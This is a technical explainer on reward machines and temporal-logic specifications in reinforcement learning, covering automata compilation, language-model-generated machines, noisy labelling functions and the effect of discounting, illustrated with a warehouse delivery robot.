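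An agent that cannot see the machine's state can fail to learn the task. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) trained agents for 1,000 episodes on a grid where they had to visit the letters A, B, C and D in order. Stepping onto C is correct if the agent has already visited A and B, and a failure otherwise. Agents that could see their progress through the task learned to complete it reliably, but agents trained with RMLGym, an older framework that hides this information, did not. Agents trained with the new method still learned the task even after the researchers removed its small rewards for partial progress, so the visible state accounts for the difference.

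A visible machine also lets the program learn more from each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must fetch coffee and bring it to an office. If the robot enters the office without coffee, ordinary Q-learning records only that the step earned nothing. A program that can use δᵤ and δᵣ also computes what the same step would have earned in every other machine state, and learns from those imagined steps too. The robot can therefore learn the way to the office before it first finds the coffee. When the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning with these added steps still converges to the best policy.

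### Compiling formulas into machines

Filling in the table by hand is impractical for a machine with hundreds of states. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte et al., 2019) automates this step and proposes the reward machine as a common form for many specification languages, including regular expressions, LTL over finite runs, a variant of LTL that looks back at the past, and parts of TLA+, a language for designing concurrent software. A learning algorithm for reward machines then works with all of these languages, and an engineer can combine several of them in one task.

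The input is a list of pairs, (r₁ : φ₁) to (rₙ : φₙ). Each pair means that the learner receives rᵢ at every step where the run so far satisfies the formula φᵢ. The translation has two steps:

1. A program turns each formula into a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has exactly one next state for each state and label, and it accepts a finite sequence if it ends in an accepting state.
2. The program combines the DFAs into one reward machine whose state lists the current state of each DFA. Every move pays the sum of the rᵢ for those DFAs that are in an accepting state after it.

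Camacho and colleagues prove that this machine gives exactly the rewards specified in the list. If the DFAs have m₁, …, mₙ states, the machine has at most m₁ × … × mₙ states.

For the until reading, the DFA has the three states of the delivery machine, with delivered as the accepting one. Once a run satisfies this formula, it keeps satisfying it, so the compiled machine gives a reward of 1 again at every step after the delivery. In an endless run this is harmless, because it multiplies every policy's discounted return by the same factor, 1/(1 − gamma). In runs of fixed length, it favours early deliveries even without discounting. The engineer can prevent this by making delivered terminal, as in the handmade machine, or by writing a formula that is true only at the moment of the first delivery. One example is (not c and not d) U (d and final), where "final" is true only at the last step of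 the run so far. Camacho and colleagues use "final" this way in the coffee task, so that the robot cannot get the reward twice.

The engineer, not the compiler, chooses the numbers r₁ to rₙ. The choice hardly matters when there is only one formula, since any positive number gives the same ranking of policies. But if there are two, say one for the delivery and one for a prompt return to the dock, the engineer must again decide how much reward each is worth relative to the other, as with the step penalty in the two aisles.

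### Runs that never end

This method suits formulas that a finite run can settle, such as the until reading. A collision proves that a run violates the always reading, (F d) and (G not c), but no finite run proves that this reading holds, because a collision could still happen later. If the engineer compiles it as a formula over finite runs anyway, with a reward of 1, a robot that delivers at step 5 and hits a shelf at step 8 collects the reward at steps 5, 6 and 7, although the run as a whole is a failure.

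An endless run has no last state, so an automaton for endless runs needs a different rule for acceptance. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. For the always reading, it can have the same three states as before, with delivered as the accepting state but no longer terminal:

| Current state | On c | On d without c | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| carrying | collided | delivered | carrying |
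| delivered (accepting) | collided | delivered | delivered |
| collided | collided | collided | collided |

When the robot hits the shelf at step 8, the automaton is in state *delivered* after steps 5, 6 and 7 and in state *collided* after step 8 and every later step, so it rejects the run. This automaton is deterministic and has a move for every label in every state. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) notes that such an automaton has exactly one run for each infinite sequence, so the product works as before.

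The always reading is an easy case, because some LTL formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. One is F G not c, which means "from some point on, there are no more collisions". If a deterministic Büchi automaton for it existed, it would have to reach an accepting state after enough steps without a collision. A collision could then happen, followed by enough steps without one for the automaton to reach an accepting state again, and this could repeat forever. The automaton would then accept a run with infinitely many collisions, which violates the formula.

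One solution is a stronger acceptance rule. A deterministic Rabin automaton has pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second set infinitely often. For F G not c, two states are enough. The run must visit "collision just now" only finitely often and "no collision just now" infinitely often. This rule is awkward for learning because, while a designer can reward every visit to a good state, it is much harder to design a reward that allows any finite number of visits to bad states.

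The alternative is to keep the Büchi rule and allow some choice. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata. Such an automaton starts in a part where several moves may be possible, then jumps, without reading a label, to a part where every move is fixed. For F G not c it looks like this:

- Waiting: stay on any label, or jump to clean at any time.
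- Clean (accepting): stay as long as there is no collision, and go to failed on c.
- Failed: stay forever.

In the product, the jump becomes an extra action for the learner. If the robot jumps too early, the next collision sends the automaton to the failed state. If the robot never jumps, the automaton never reaches an accepting state. The robot does best to jump only after reaching a part of the warehouse where its policy causes no more collisions.

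Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, chose these automata over Rabin automata and credit the choice with avoiding difficulties that affected earlier proposals. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same choice, on the grounds that Rabin automata and unrestricted nondeterministic Büchi automata each cause problems in reinforcement learning. When an automaton's nondeterminism is unrestricted, the right move can depend on random events that have not happened yet. The learner cannot foresee them, so even its best policy in the product may have a lower probability of acceptance than the true satisfaction probability. Büchi automata that never cause this loss are called good-for-MDPs. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses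 them to specify tasks from the omega-regular languages, which include everything LTL can express and more. Finding a reward that makes a learner seek infinitely many visits to an accepting state is a separate and harder problem.

### What a large automaton costs

A short formula can have a very large automaton. For LTL over finite runs, and for the LTL formulas that a finite run can settle, Camacho and colleagues report that the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case. The doubly exponential function 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, is 16 for n = 2, 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. They add that existing tools work well in practice, and everyday tasks rarely come near the worst case.

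A simpler kind of growth is common, however. If a robot has to visit ten stations in any order, the machine has to record which ones it has already visited, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In a warehouse with 1,000 positions, the product then has about a million states. If the order is fixed, the machine needs only 11 states and the product has 11,000. An engineer who does not care about the order may therefore want to fix it and accept longer routes.

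A tabular learner needs experience of every product state that matters, so a machine with a hundred times as many states can need a hundred times as much experience. Reusing each step for all machine states saves most of that experience, but the program must update up to 1,024 entries for every step the robot takes. The number of states multiplies in the same way when a model checker combines the automaton with a model of the warehouse. The model checker must also include every combination the policy can reach, however rarely, whereas a learner can work adequately with poor estimates for the rare ones.

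### Beyond finite machines

A finite machine cannot count without limit. Suppose a robot picks up packages one by one and must then deliver exactly as many as it picked up. If there can be more than k different numbers of pickups, a machine with k states must end up in the same state for two of them. It then responds identically to the same deliveries in both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a similar example of what reward machines cannot express, which is counting how often the agent has reached a state.

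A real robot's load is limited, so a finite machine can track it. If the robot carries at most 20 packages, 21 states per stage of the task are enough. In practice, the extensions that follow mostly make specifications shorter and, in some cases, make the learner's tables smaller.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the reward machine. A move can add or subtract a fixed number from a counter, and can depend on whether the counter is zero. If the task is to deliver as many items as were picked up, the machine adds 1 per pickup, subtracts 1 per delivery, and gives a reward when the counter returns to zero. In one test, an office robot collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each recipient and delivers everything. The counting automaton has three non-terminal states however much mail there is, while the equivalent reward machine needs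 more states as the maximum amount of mail increases. The counts are still part of the product state, so Bester and colleagues cap the length of a run to keep them finite.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) introduces pushdown reward machines, which have a stack in place of counters. The machine can add or remove symbols only at the top of the stack. This suits tasks that undo earlier steps in reverse order, such as finding a treasure in a maze and returning by exactly the same path. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in, and the top symbol determines each move on the way out.

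A policy that sees the whole stack may face about a million cases after ten moves, since four directions allow 4¹⁰ sequences. A policy that sees only the top symbol has five cases, the four directions and an empty stack. Agents that saw only the top symbol learned the task in mazes of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 squares, while agents that saw the whole stack learned it only in the 5×5 maze. Agents using counting automata also learned it only in the 5×5 maze with ordinary Q-learning, and in none of the mazes with experience reuse.

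The comparison puts counting automata at a disadvantage because they have to encode the path as one large number and build it up by repeated additions. Varricchione and colleagues also limited each episode's running time, and they suspect that this cut many of those episodes short. On a counting task from Bester and colleagues' work, the top-symbol agent and the counting automaton with experience reuse did about equally well.

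Seeing less of the stack can also be a disadvantage. In a delivery test on a 20×20 grid, the stack held the types of location to visit, such as a shopping mall or a clothing store, and there could be several locations of each type. A robot that knows only the next type may choose a location far from the one it must visit afterwards. Among agents that learned separate policies for the parts of the task, those that saw two symbols learned eight deliveries fastest. When agents trained on only four deliveries and were tested on eight, this advantage disappeared, but the agents that saw two symbols still learned to complete all eight.

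Donnelly and colleagues take their specifications from the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), a language for writing monitors, which are programs that check a running system event by event. RML specifications can contain variables. In their main test, the letter A shows a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent must then visit B, then C, and then visit D N times. Their method learned the task for every N. The counting automata failed for N above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had defined their events up to 3, a limit they describe as arbitrary. For N up to 3, a counting automaton with experience reuse learned faster than the RML machine.

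A second comparison, of specification size, uses a task in which the agent sees A some number of times, then B, and must go to C if the number of As was below a limit M and to D otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues state that both reward machines and counting automata need a number of branches that grows with M, while the RML specification stays the same size. But a counting automaton can handle this task with the same number of states for every M, because Bester and colleagues allow a move to add any fixed number to the counter. The machine can load its counter with M at the start, subtract 1 for every A until it reaches zero, and check at B whether the counter is still above zero.

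An RML monitor can have infinitely many states, and tabular Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only tasks whose monitors have finitely many states. They did not determine exactly which tasks RML can express.

Extra expressive power also makes a specification harder for a verifier to use. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so no general procedure can decide whether a two-counter machine will ever reach a given state. With a single stack and a finite model of the warehouse, a program can still decide whether the robot could ever reach a forbidden state. Capping the length of runs makes the question decidable for counters too, but the verifier then has to check every combination of counter values that can arise within the cap.

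## Reward machines written by language models, and how their propositions are tied to observations

A compiler reliably turns a formula into a reward machine, but somebody has to write the formula first. Because the machine is only a table of states, labels and rewards, a language model can also write it directly from the task text, much as it would write a small program. This saves one translation but leaves no one-line formula for a person to read and confirm. Either way, the machine can be used only if something determines at every step whether d or c holds.

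### An automaton as a hint

In *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind, LARL-RM, around GPT-3.5-Turbo. In their example, a self-driving car has to turn right at a traffic light. They told the model to answer as an expert in American traffic rules and asked it for the steps. They then prompted it to match each step to a fixed set of propositions (the light is green, there is a car on the left, there is a pedestrian on the right) and to give the states and transitions. The result was a small automaton that waits until the light is green and the way is clear.

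This automaton does not define the task. In LARL-RM, the environment pays rewards according to a reward machine that the learning program does not know and has to work out from experience. The automaton narrows the search by marking which label sequences could earn a reward at all:

1. The agent explores while the program predicts its rewards from a guessed machine. The program stores every run whose rewards differ from the prediction.
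2. A logic solver finds the smallest machine that fits all the stored runs and is compatible with the automaton.
3. If a run earns a reward although the automaton rejects it, the program adds that run to the prompt and asks the language model for a new automaton. After a fixed number of requests, it carries on without one.

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues report that this sped up learning by 30% in two case studies. A mistake by the language model wastes time here but doesn't change the task, because the program can always check the automaton against the rewards from the environment. The warehouse robot's reward comes from the reward machine itself, so the machine has to be correct, because there are no separate rewards to check it against.

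People also make mistakes in these tables. In the automaton that Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues drew for the full trip, the car waits if the light is not green, *or* there is no car, *or* there is no pedestrian. So at a green light with a clear road, the conditions for waiting and driving are both true. The condition is correct in the smaller automaton that they print as an example of the language model's output.

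### ARM-FM

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) makes the generated machine part of the reward. From a task description and a picture of the environment, GPT-4o writes the machine, the labelling functions (as Python code) and a plain-English instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft and GPT-4o revises it, for several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round.

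A program converts each instruction into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The policy receives the embedding of the current instruction instead of the machine state's number. Its inputs for fetching a blue key and fetching a red key are therefore similar, even in different tasks, which helps the learner reuse what it knows.

Creus Castanver and colleagues tested this in four environments, averaging over three training runs:

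| Environment | Task | With the generated machine | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, three hard tasks | Find keys and open doors in a grid of rooms | Near-perfect reward on all three | No progress |
| Craftium, a 3D world like Minecraft | Gather wood, stone and iron, then mine a diamond | Completes the whole sequence | Minimal progress |
| Meta-World | Move objects with a robot arm | Higher success on most tasks | Lower success on most tasks |
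| XLand-MiniGrid | Learn up to ten grid tasks at once | High success even with ten | Success falls as tasks are added |

On MiniGrid, the baselines without a reward machine were DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), DQN with a curiosity bonus, and ReAct, in which a language model chooses the actions. In the other three environments, the baseline was the same learning algorithm without a reward machine. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two XLand tasks also solved a third, made up of familiar sub-goals, without further training.

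These differences are large, but much of the improvement comes from using reward machines in general. The agents without a machine received a reward only at the end of a long task, while the others also received rewards for partial progress and could see which stage they had reached. The total reward for agents with a machine still included the benchmark's own reward for success, so the machine was never the only definition of the task.

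GPT-4o's reward machines needed human correction on some tasks. They needed none on Craftium, presumably because the model's training data included a lot about Minecraft. On one MiniGrid task, a person had to point out that the agent might drop the key after picking it up. On another, the first machine gave too few intermediate rewards. On Meta-World, the states and transitions were right but the reward values were not, so agents learned to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. A person had to rescale the rewards, just as someone had to choose the right step penalty for the two aisles.

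Creus Castanver and colleagues also had open models of various sizes write reward machines, labelling code and instructions for 1,000 XLand tasks. Larger models did better, and Mistral-Small was better at writing the machines than the labelling code. Another language model judged the results, and its judgments are weaker evidence than a comparison with machines known to be correct.

### How often the machine is right

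Two later tests make that comparison. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and o3 write machines for four tasks on a small grid with coloured triangles and circles. Each model made five attempts per task, and the team checked the machines by hand. All 20 of o3's machines were correct. GPT-4o got 15 right and failed all five attempts at the most complex task, which is to visit all six objects, with red before blue and blue before green. The team's own machine for this task has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each of GPT-4o's attempts at it had one wrong transition, which was enough to change which behaviour earns a reward.

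Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, ran a larger test with Gemma-4-31B, an open model, on 12 tasks in three environments: a similar grid, a simulated robot arm with a drawer and a window, and a 3D room with balls and boxes to pick up. The model wrote the propositions first and then the machine, ten times for each task. A machine counted as correct if it was trace-equivalent to an expert's, meaning that both reach success on the same label sequences. Parac and Ardon checked this for sequences up to a length of 15. Of the 120 machines, 114 were correct. The other six were malformed in ways a program can detect, such as having two transitions that applied to the same label. When the model received the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were correct.

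These scores depended heavily on prompting the model to write a separate machine for each independent part of the task. A program then combined the machines. When the model had to write a single machine for the whole task, it got only 87 of 120 correct, even with the expert's propositions. It failed all 30 attempts at the three robot-arm tasks whose steps can come in more than one order.

The prompt also resolved ambiguities in the tasks. One task in the 3D room is to pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box. The English doesn't specify whether picking up a ball in between matters, but the prompt for that room instructs the model to treat any pickup out of turn as a failure when the order is strict. The perfect score therefore measures agreement with the expert after someone has spelled out the conventions, which a warehouse engineer would also have to do.

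A reward machine's format can determine which of two readings a task gets without anyone noticing. In RM-VLM, a run ends as soon as the machine as a whole reaches success. Another task in the 3D room is to pick up three balls in order "but never pick up a box". Its machine stops at the third ball, so picking up a box after that has no effect, and "never" means "not before the task is done". For the delivery task, a machine that stops at success can only express the "until" reading, which forbids collisions until delivery. To forbid them after delivery as well, the machine needs a *delivered* state that it can still leave when a collision happens, as in the Büchi automaton for (F d) and (G not c).

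### What a verifier can do with the reward

A verifier can work with a generated machine without a formula. It ignores the rewards and computes the probability that the machine reaches its success state. For the delivery machine, this is the probability of satisfying (not c) U d. Machines for tasks that repeat forever have no success state, but the verifier can check whether the transition that completes a cycle occurs infinitely often.

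Language models can also supply rewards without a reward machine. Creus Castanver and colleagues describe two systems from 2023 that do this, Eureka and Motif. In Eureka, a language model writes the reward function as ordinary code and improves it over many rounds. In Motif, a language model compares pieces of behaviour, and its preferences are used to train a reward model, which is a network that outputs rewards. *From Words to Rewards* (Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses a language model to turn people's comments on the agent's behaviour into labels for individual states, and a reward model learns from these labels. In studies with human participants, this method needed fewer interactions than the comparison methods.

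Such rewards can capture qualities that are hard to express as a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a movement is too jerky. They can train an agent well, but they do not define which runs count as a success. If the reward is simple enough, a model checker can compute its expected total, but that total does not show how often the robot collides. To check for collisions, the engineer has to write a separate property, which can again become inconsistent with the reward.

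### Code, classifiers and vision-language models

Both formulas and machines need a labelling function for their propositions. The simplest is code that reads the simulator's internal state, as in ARM-FM. For c, it might be one line that compares the contact force on the robot's frame with a threshold. The labels are exact unless the code has a mistake. But a real warehouse has no such variables to read, and the robot still needs labels after training because its policy depends on the machine's state. If the robot cannot tell that it has delivered the package, the machine stays in *carrying* and the robot keeps acting as if it still had the package.

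Li and colleagues replace the code with neural-network classifiers trained on labelled recordings to recognise each proposition. For their grid, they recorded 5,000 runs of 100 random moves. For a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes, they made 350 recordings while steering the arm by hand. A hand-written function labelled both sets of recordings, though they note that people could do this instead. The agent then learns each new task from the machine and the classifiers' labels, without seeing a true label or reward.

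The agents learned tasks that the recordings did not contain. The robot arm held up the red box for 736 steps in the longest recording, and for about 1,538 steps under the trained policy. No recording showed the arm deliberately handling more than one box, yet the agent learned to pick up all three in order. The robot-arm agent learned nothing without extra rewards for progress towards each proposition. As a comparison, Li and colleagues trained a network on the same recordings to predict the rewards of whole tasks. On the robot arm, policies trained on the network's predicted rewards earned high predicted reward but close to zero true reward.

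This is good evidence for learning propositions one at a time. Five propositions are enough to express any of the grid tasks, and the reward machine combines them by exact rules, so the only learned part of the reward is recognizing whether each proposition is true. By contrast, the network for whole tasks had to learn from very few successful examples.

Classifiers still need labelled recordings. Parac and Ardon obtain the labels from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. They show Gemma-4-31B the frames of a recording and ask about one proposition at a time, such as "Is the drawer open?", with one example image where it holds and one where it does not. A small network then learns from the answers, since the large model is too slow to query at every step. The quality of the answers varied a lot:

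| Proposition | True in | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent is on a red object (grid) | 5.5% of frames | 99.6% | 94.0% | 98.9% |
| Cube is in the drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drawer is open | 31.9% | 74.6% | 56.3% | 90.1% |
| Window is fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% | 42.8% | 40.3% |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that get a "yes". For the window, the model did worse than a program that always answers "no", which would be right in 63.9% of frames.

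Accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a labelling function detects rare events. In the long aisle, a collision happens on one trip in a hundred, and a trip takes 20 steps, so about one step in 2,000 involves a collision. A labelling function that never labels a step as a collision would be 99.95% accurate.

Parac and Ardon compared RM-VLM with two methods that ask a vision-language model about the whole task, one to estimate progress and one to detect success, and with simple imitation of the recordings. Even with imperfect labels, RM-VLM did better on all 12 tasks. It placed the cube in the drawer in 87% of runs, compared with 6% for the best of the other methods.

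One reason is that a reward machine supplies memory of which steps the agent has completed. For the task "reach a triangle, then reach a circle", the vision-language model estimated progress from single frames, which do not show whether the agent has already been to the triangle. The rank correlation between its estimates and the true order of the frames was 0.54. Splitting each run at the moment when the agent reached the triangle raised the correlation to 0.99.

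These policy-learning experiments used machines and propositions written by experts, not the generated ones. The 114 correct machines and the success rates come from separate tests, and no experiment tested the full process from English to trained policy. Since nearly all the generated machines matched the expert's, using them might have given similar success rates on these 12 tasks.

### Keeping track when labels may be wrong

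A single wrong label can affect a reward machine for the rest of a run. One false report of c sends the delivery machine to *collided*, where it stays. Suppose, as before, that a collision only scrapes the robot, which can still deliver the package. Suppose also that the labelling function falsely reports a collision at 5% of the steps without one. The probability that a collision-free trip has no false report before arrival is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, for the 4 steps in the short aisle, and only about 0.38 for the 19 steps in the long aisle. The average reward falls to about 0.73 for the short aisle and 0.37 for the long one, so a learner trained on these labels picks the short aisle, although the long one is far safer.

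RM-VLM therefore keeps a belief, a probability for each machine state, and updates it after every reported label. Write b(u) for the current belief in state u, L for the true label and o for the reported one. The first step is to work out, for every pair of states u and u′, how likely it is that the machine moves from u to u′ and the labelling function reports o:

C(u, u′, o) = the sum of P(L | u) · P(o | L) over all labels L with δᵤ(u, L) = u′

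Here P(L | u) is the prior probability of the true label, before the report, and P(o | L) comes from the labelling function's error rates. The new belief in u′ is the sum of b(u) · C(u, u′, o) over all states u, divided by a constant that makes the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the robot is certainly in *carrying*, 2% of steps involve a collision, and the labelling function reports 90% of real collisions as well as its 5% of false ones. After a report of c, there are two possibilities:

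- Real collision: 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018
- False report: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049

The belief in *collided* becomes 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27%. The reward at each step is the change in the expected total reward so far. If the robot then certainly delivers the package and c is not reported again, it earns about 0.73 instead of 0. When the belief is certain at every step, the rewards are the machine's ordinary ones.

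The prior can also rule out impossible labels. Every object on the grid has a colour and a shape, so "red" without a shape must be an error. In Parac and Ardon's worked example, with the same error rates, a report of "red" alone leaves a 94% belief that the agent has not yet reached a red object, while a report of "red" and "circle" together gives an 84% belief that it has.

To test this, they flipped each true label on the grid with a fixed probability. "Six objects" is the task on which GPT-4o's machines failed. In "avoid triangles", the agent has to visit a red, a blue and a green object without stepping on a triangle.

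| Labels flipped | Six objects: trusting labels | Six objects: belief | Avoid triangles: trusting labels | Avoid triangles: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.79 |

When 2% of labels were wrong, an agent that trusted them was in the wrong machine state at some point in 46% of runs on the first task and 37% on the second. The belief recovers much of the loss, but success on the first task still falls by a fifth at this error rate.

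The test is also easier than a warehouse would be. The flips were independent, as the update assumes, whereas a camera with no view of a shelf's corner will repeat the same error in frame after frame. The program was also given the exact flip rate. Assuming twice the true rate made little difference when the true rate was 2%, but success on the first task dropped to zero when it was 5%. In practice, the error rates have to be estimated from recordings with true labels, so RM-VLM reduces manual labelling but does not eliminate it.

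The robot arm's hardest task, Close+Lock, was to close and lock both the drawer and the window. The agent succeeded in 53% of runs with labels from the vision-language model, compared with 97% with true labels. Parac and Ardon attribute this to poor recognition of a closed drawer and window, which is consistent with the error rates in the table above. But label errors don't fully explain the result, because a different learning algorithm reached 92% on the same task with labels from the vision-language model, though it did worse than the first algorithm on the two tasks with the cube.

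An agent that treated the labels as correct reached only 16% on Close+Lock. Its machine also lacked some states that the belief version used, such as *unlocked*, so the belief update may not explain the whole gap between 16% and 53%.

For a rare danger such as a collision, the prior needs closer study than it received in these experiments. In RM-VLM, it depends on the machine's state, not on the robot's location. If the engineer sets it to 2% per step for the whole warehouse, it is about right for the short aisle but 40 times too high for the long one. With the error rates from the example, the average reward is then about 0.9 in the short aisle and 0.74 in the long one. The learner still wrongly picks the short aisle, although using the belief has narrowed the gap.

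### When the labelling function misses a collision

Missed collisions make the results look better than they are, while false reports at least tend to show up as poor results. Suppose there are no false reports and a scraped robot still delivers. If the labelling function misses half of all collisions, half of the bad trips in each aisle count as clean. In the last column, it instead misses 95% of the collisions in the short aisle, perhaps because the light is poor there, and none in the long one.

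| | True labels | Half missed in both aisles | 95% missed in the short aisle only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Long aisle | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

Each number is both the average undiscounted reward from the machine and the satisfaction probability that a verifier computes with the same labelling function. When half of the collisions go undetected everywhere, the learner still chooses the long aisle, but the short one now meets the required 0.95. In the last column, the learner chooses the short aisle and the verifier approves it at 0.995, although the robot hits something on about one trip in ten.

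The ranking flips once the labelling function misses more than 90% of the collisions in the short aisle. That is a high rate, but training tends to lead the agent to such places, because a route where collisions go undetected earns more reward than an equally dangerous one where they are detected. A belief based on one error rate for the whole warehouse would not help much, since it treats the absence of a report as equally good evidence that no collision occurred in a dark aisle and in a bright one.

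The model checker calculates correctly from the labels it receives, but those labels miss some collisions. The reward and the verdict agree because both depend on the same faulty labels. To discover the missed collisions, the engineer needs evidence that does not pass through the labelling function, such as readings from a bumper switch or a count of damaged shelves.

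## When maximising reward maximises the chance of meeting the specification

Even if the labelling function makes no mistakes and the reward machine matches the formula, the policy with the highest return may not be the one most likely to satisfy the formula. This is because the return depends on how the learner adds up the rewards as well as on when the machine outputs them.

### How discounting picks the wrong aisle

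The delivery machine for the until reading pays 1 on delivery and nothing otherwise. With gamma at 0.99, the two aisles compare as follows:

| | Satisfaction probability | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Short aisle | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.99⁵ = 0.856 |
| Long aisle | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.810 |

A perfect learner takes the short aisle, which the verifier rates lower. The reward has no step penalty this time, but discounting has a similar effect. Although the long aisle is 10% more likely to end in a clean delivery (0.99 against 0.90), discounting over its fifteen extra steps cuts the value of that delivery by 14%.

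With a gamma closer to 1, the delay matters less. The long aisle comes out ahead if

0.99 · gamma²⁰ > 0.90 · gamma⁵, which means gamma¹⁵ > 0.909,

so gamma has to be above about 0.9937. An engineer who knows the lengths and risks of both aisles can work this out, but the learner starts without the risks, and the threshold depends on them. If the short aisle's risk were 2%, gamma would have to exceed 0.9993. At 1.1% it would have to exceed 0.9999.

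The engineer could instead keep gamma at 0.99 and subtract a penalty P for each collision. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the penalty is not discounted. The long aisle then wins if

0.810 − 0.01 P > 0.856 − 0.10 P,

which holds for any P above about 0.51. But if the short aisle's risk were 2%, its return without the penalty would be 0.98 × 0.99⁵ = 0.932, and the condition would become 0.810 − 0.01 P > 0.932 − 0.02 P. The penalty would then have to be above 12.2, about 24 times as large.

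An enormous penalty is not a safe default either. If the robot can also stay in its dock and earn 0, a penalty above 81 makes the long aisle worse than staying there. If the short aisle's risk were 1.1%, no penalty of any size would make the long aisle the best choice. The short aisle would be best for penalties up to about 85, and staying in the dock would be best above that.

### A translation that works for any probabilities

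Alur and colleagues define a translation as a program that takes the states, the actions, the initial state, the labelling function and the specification, but not the transition probabilities, and returns a reward. The translation is optimality-preserving if, for all possible transition probabilities, every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the specification. The converse need not hold, so the reward may rule out some of the policies that are best for the specification, such as needlessly slow ones.

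They prove that no such translation exists from reachability ("eventually b") to discounted reward. The proof uses an environment in which the agent chooses once between a direct route to the goal and a waiting state:

1. Suppose that the direct route always succeeds and that the agent can never leave the waiting state. The direct route is the right choice, so any correct reward machine must give it a higher return, by some margin.
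2. Because of discounting, everything that happens after a certain step t adds up to less than half of that margin.
3. Now change the probabilities slightly. The direct route fails once in a long while, and at each step an agent in the waiting state has a tiny chance of moving to the goal. Waiting now reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is the better choice for the specification. But the agent is almost certainly still waiting at step t, so the returns have hardly changed and the direct route still earns more.

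Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and gamma is 0.99. The direct route takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.95. An agent that waits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving to the goal at each step, so it eventually gets there with probability 1. Yet the learner chooses the direct route, because that is worth 0.94 and waiting is worth only 0.09. Raising gamma to 0.99999 fixes this case, because waiting is then worth 0.99. But if the chance per step is 1 in 100,000, waiting is worth only 0.50, and the learner chooses wrongly again. For every gamma below 1, a small enough chance per step leads to the same wrong choice.

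The proof does not depend on the machine having finitely many states, so it also rules out rewards that depend on the entire history of the run. With small changes, it covers safety specifications ("never c").

### Paying for every step after success

Limit-average reward, the long-run average per step, avoids this problem. For reachability, Alur and colleagues use a machine that gives a reward of 0 at every step until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. The average is 1 for any run that reaches the goal, however late, and 0 for any run that never does, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the goal. For safety, the machine gives 1 at every step until something bad happens and 0 afterwards. Both translations preserve optimality, and both machines need only the labels as input.

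Both readings of the delivery sentence can be handled in the same way, with a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every step in *delivered*. Under the until reading, once the rewards start, they never stop. Under the always reading, a later collision stops them, and the average reward falls to 0 no matter how long the robot had been collecting them. In both cases, the expected average reward equals the probability of satisfying the specification.

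For the until reading, an even simpler option is to keep the delivery machine and drop the discounting, since its expected total reward is then the satisfaction probability. This also works for the always reading if the machine gives a reward of −1 at the first collision after a delivery. With discounting, the −1 would not fully cancel the earlier 1, because later rewards count for less. A robot that delivers at step 5 and hits a shelf at step 8 would get a small positive return of gamma⁵ − gamma⁸, even though the run failed.

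### Why learners discount anyway

Dropping gamma solves the problem, but most learners use it, partly because it helps them correct overestimates. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus gamma times the value of the best action afterwards. Suppose the robot can wait in the dock indefinitely, and the estimate for waiting starts at 5, far above anything the robot can earn. With gamma at 1, each update computes 0 + 5 = 5, so the error persists. With gamma at 0.99, each update can shrink the estimate by up to 1% until it is no longer the highest. This shrinking, called a contraction, is the basis of the usual proof that Q-learning converges.

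Even with correct estimates, the robot may never deliver. Without discounting, waiting one step and then taking the long aisle is worth 0.99, the same as setting off immediately, so a robot that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never sets off. Hahn and colleagues met such ties in their experiments, so their software chooses at random among the actions with the highest value, and the robot eventually sets off.

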